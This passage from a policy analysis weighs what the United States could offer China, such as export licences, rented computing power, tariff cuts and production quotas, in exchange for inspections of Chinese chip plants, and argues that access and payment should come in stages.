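| Rented computing power | Yes, almost immediately | No | Congress | Security services |
| Limits on use of inspection data | Yes, and perhaps secretly | No | Intelligence agencies | The military |
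| Tariff cuts | Yes | No | Protected industries | Officials who won't trade security for commerce |

A halt to new US export controls would suit this deal unusually well. It would be a concession to China, and it would also remove much of the harm that China fears from inspections, so China would need fewer other concessions in return for granting access.

Triolo thinks Beijing probably sought assurances about new controls in September. But Chinese officials already regard any new control as a violation of the trade truce the two leaders reached in Busan in October 2025. They might refuse to give anything up in exchange for a promise they think they already have.

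Trump also could not promise a halt on behalf of Congress. By late September the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the MATCH Act, which would require allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to bring their limits on sales of chipmaking machines closer to American ones. A president could veto such a bill, but not easily, because it also funds the armed forces.

The effects of relaxing existing controls would depend on the product. Finished chips would add to China's stock without changing what its plants make, and inspectors could track them by serial number. Chipmaking machines or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would raise production. SemiAnalysis describes memory as the scarcest part. If the United States offered it in exchange for extra access, it would get an accurate count of China's chip output, but the added memory would also have multiplied that output.

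Any sale would meet opposition in Washington and Beijing. FDD called the H200 decision a concession that would set a harmful precedent for later negotiations. Lawmakers from both American parties worry about China's access to Nvidia's chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. In China, supporters of self-reliance would say that imports take customers from Huawei, an argument already implied by the government's treatment of the H200.

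Washington could offer information about American chips in return for extra access in China. Company filings leave large gaps on Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, so American companies could show Chinese inspectors their internal chip counts, or open data centres earlier and more fully than China had to.

Exchanging records on plants and data centres would not change anyone's output, and it would bring the two sides' gains in knowledge closer together. Neither government could take back the information it had shared, so neither would have the advantage of a concession it could cancel. They could exchange the records simultaneously, covering a few plants and data centres at a time.

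The American military would object to inspections if the data centres were also used for secret work. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that later inspections do less damage. This separation would be much cheaper to arrange before the data centres are built. Beijing would value the offer of access if it feared a secret American training run, but much less if it mainly wanted to escape export controls.

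Under the draft treaty's annual production cap, the United States could accept a larger quota for China in return for extra access. If the quota rose from 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) a year to a million while Chinese plants could make only 400,000, the concession would neither benefit China nor harm the United States that year. It would matter only if Chinese production later grew past 500,000.

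The two governments may disagree about that growth, which could help them reach a deal. If Beijing expects to reach a million in three years and Washington thinks its export controls will prevent that, Beijing will value the quota highly and Washington will think it is conceding little. They would have to agree on the quota before inspections began, because inspections might show that one of them was wrong.

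The Washington naval talks of 1921 and 1922 included a similar trade. Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. In return, the two larger navies agreed not to add fortifications at many of their Pacific bases. American codebreakers had been reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew Japan would settle for this ratio, although its delegates were asking for a higher one. China has similar reasons to hide its weaknesses until it has agreed on terms.

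Chinese companies could rent computing power from American-designed chips in other countries without taking possession of the chips. Harack and colleagues include access to AI systems and chip sharing among possible international agreements. They think agreements to share resources are feasible if the providing country can tolerate the risk of misuse. Renting lowers that risk because the owner can cut a customer off.

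The November rule has made computing power easier for Washington to trade. American suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That is about the computing power of 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese users rented the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad early in the year, so the rule could affect a large part of China's supply.

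Data centres that already provide more than the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Officials will decide case by case, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). They could grant licences for a few months at a time and renew them only if inspections took place.

Chinese companies want this computing power. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". But Beijing could fairly complain that Washington was asking it to make concessions for something its companies had been able to rent weeks earlier. Chinese security officials would also dislike having important models run on machines that the US government could order shut down.

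In the table of invented numbers, banning most uses of the data made the weak agreement acceptable to both sides. But China could hardly prove a breach of the ban.

A neutral custodian could hold the records so that Washington never sees them. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both governments would jointly build, inspect and secure. It would run programs that both had approved, on data that neither could read. They designed it mainly to check what AI data centres are computing, but it could also hold factory records. A program could compare deliveries of dies and memory with the number of finished chips, then report only whether the records matched and whether output was below the cap.

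The program could not check whether the records were true. Inspectors would still have to visit the plants to compare the figures with what was on the production line, and they would remember what they saw. Using inspectors from other countries would reduce the risk of leaks, but American intelligence agencies might not trust their findings.

**Tariff cuts** are the closest match to Poast's evidence, which is about trade offers. The United States and China already have a framework for tariff reductions covering $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Lower tariffs would not change chip output, and because they would help American buyers as well as Chinese exporters, they could easily be worth more to China than they cost the United States.

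The obstacle is that Trump has other uses for tariff cuts. He planned to ask Xi in Shenzhen to buy more from American farmers. George Chen, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, said farm trade is easier to settle than AI or chip controls. If Trump can exchange a tariff cut for soybean sales within months, he may not want to save it for an inspection agreement that could take years.

### Why access and payment should come in stages

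If China opened its plants first in exchange for export licences, Washington could learn what it wanted and then revoke the licences, but China could not take back the information. The H200 rule would not reassure Beijing, because the administration can change it at any stage, according to CNAS. H200 shipments also ended within a year of Trump's announcement, though there is no public evidence that Washington ordered the halt.

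Beijing would value a payment less if it expected Washington to cancel it. Suppose that a licence is worth 4 a year to China for three years, or 12 in total, and that opening the plants costs China 9. The deal looks good. But if Beijing sees a one-in-three chance of cancellation before each of the later payments, the licence is worth only:

4 + 4 × ⅔ + 4 × ⅔ × ⅔ ≈ 8.4

That is less than 9, so China should refuse.

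The same deal can work in stages. Suppose China opens a third of its plants each year, losing 3 each time, and Washington grants concessions worth 4 to China at the start of each year. If Washington stops, China stops opening plants, so it never loses more than it has received. Washington takes on some risk instead, because China could accept a concession and then refuse to open the plants. If Washington insisted on inspecting first, China could lose 3, which is still much less than the 9 it could lose by opening every plant at once.

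In practice, the stages would not harm China equally, because the first look at a secretive industry usually reveals the most. ChinaTalk's estimate of the stock of Chinese-designed chips spans a range of 540,000 H100e. If each of three stages halved that range, it would shrink to 270,000, then 135,000 and then 67,500, with the first stage accounting for 57% of the total reduction. China should therefore ask for a larger concession in return for the first stage, or start with the information that would harm it least.

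An agreement could start with a report from the custodian on whether output was below the cap. Later, it could let inspectors count finished chips at packaging plants. Last, it could give them access to records of dies and memory, which would show where the shortages are, but only if the earlier counts were inconsistent. It would be better to leave out the names of the shell companies that buy machines for Huawei.

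Governments could also delay disclosure. Harack and colleagues treat the delay between an activity and its verification as negotiable. A production count that arrived a year late would still show whether China had exceeded an annual cap, but it would be less useful for designing the next export control. The delay would also give a cheater an extra year before anyone noticed.

Delay also gives a government time to rewrite its records. A cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from a file, could prevent this. The code does not reveal what the file contains, but it lets the owner prove later that the file has not changed. Chinese plants could hand over a code for each month's records from the day talks began, and release the records themselves only after Washington had made its concessions. Beijing could still enter false figures from the start, but it would have to do so before it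 knew what inspectors would ask.

Some concessions are easier to divide than others. Washington could renew licences for rented computing power every month. A third country could hold finished chips in a warehouse and release a batch after each completed inspection. A promise not to impose new controls is harder to divide, although Washington could make it for six months at a time.

Any deal with a final stage has a weak point at the end, when Washington has all the information it will get but still owes China the last concession. An agreement that continued from year to year would avoid this as long as Chinese production kept changing, because Washington would need new figures to check each year's cap. But Trump has only about two years left in office, so the third year of even a three-year deal would probably depend on his successor.
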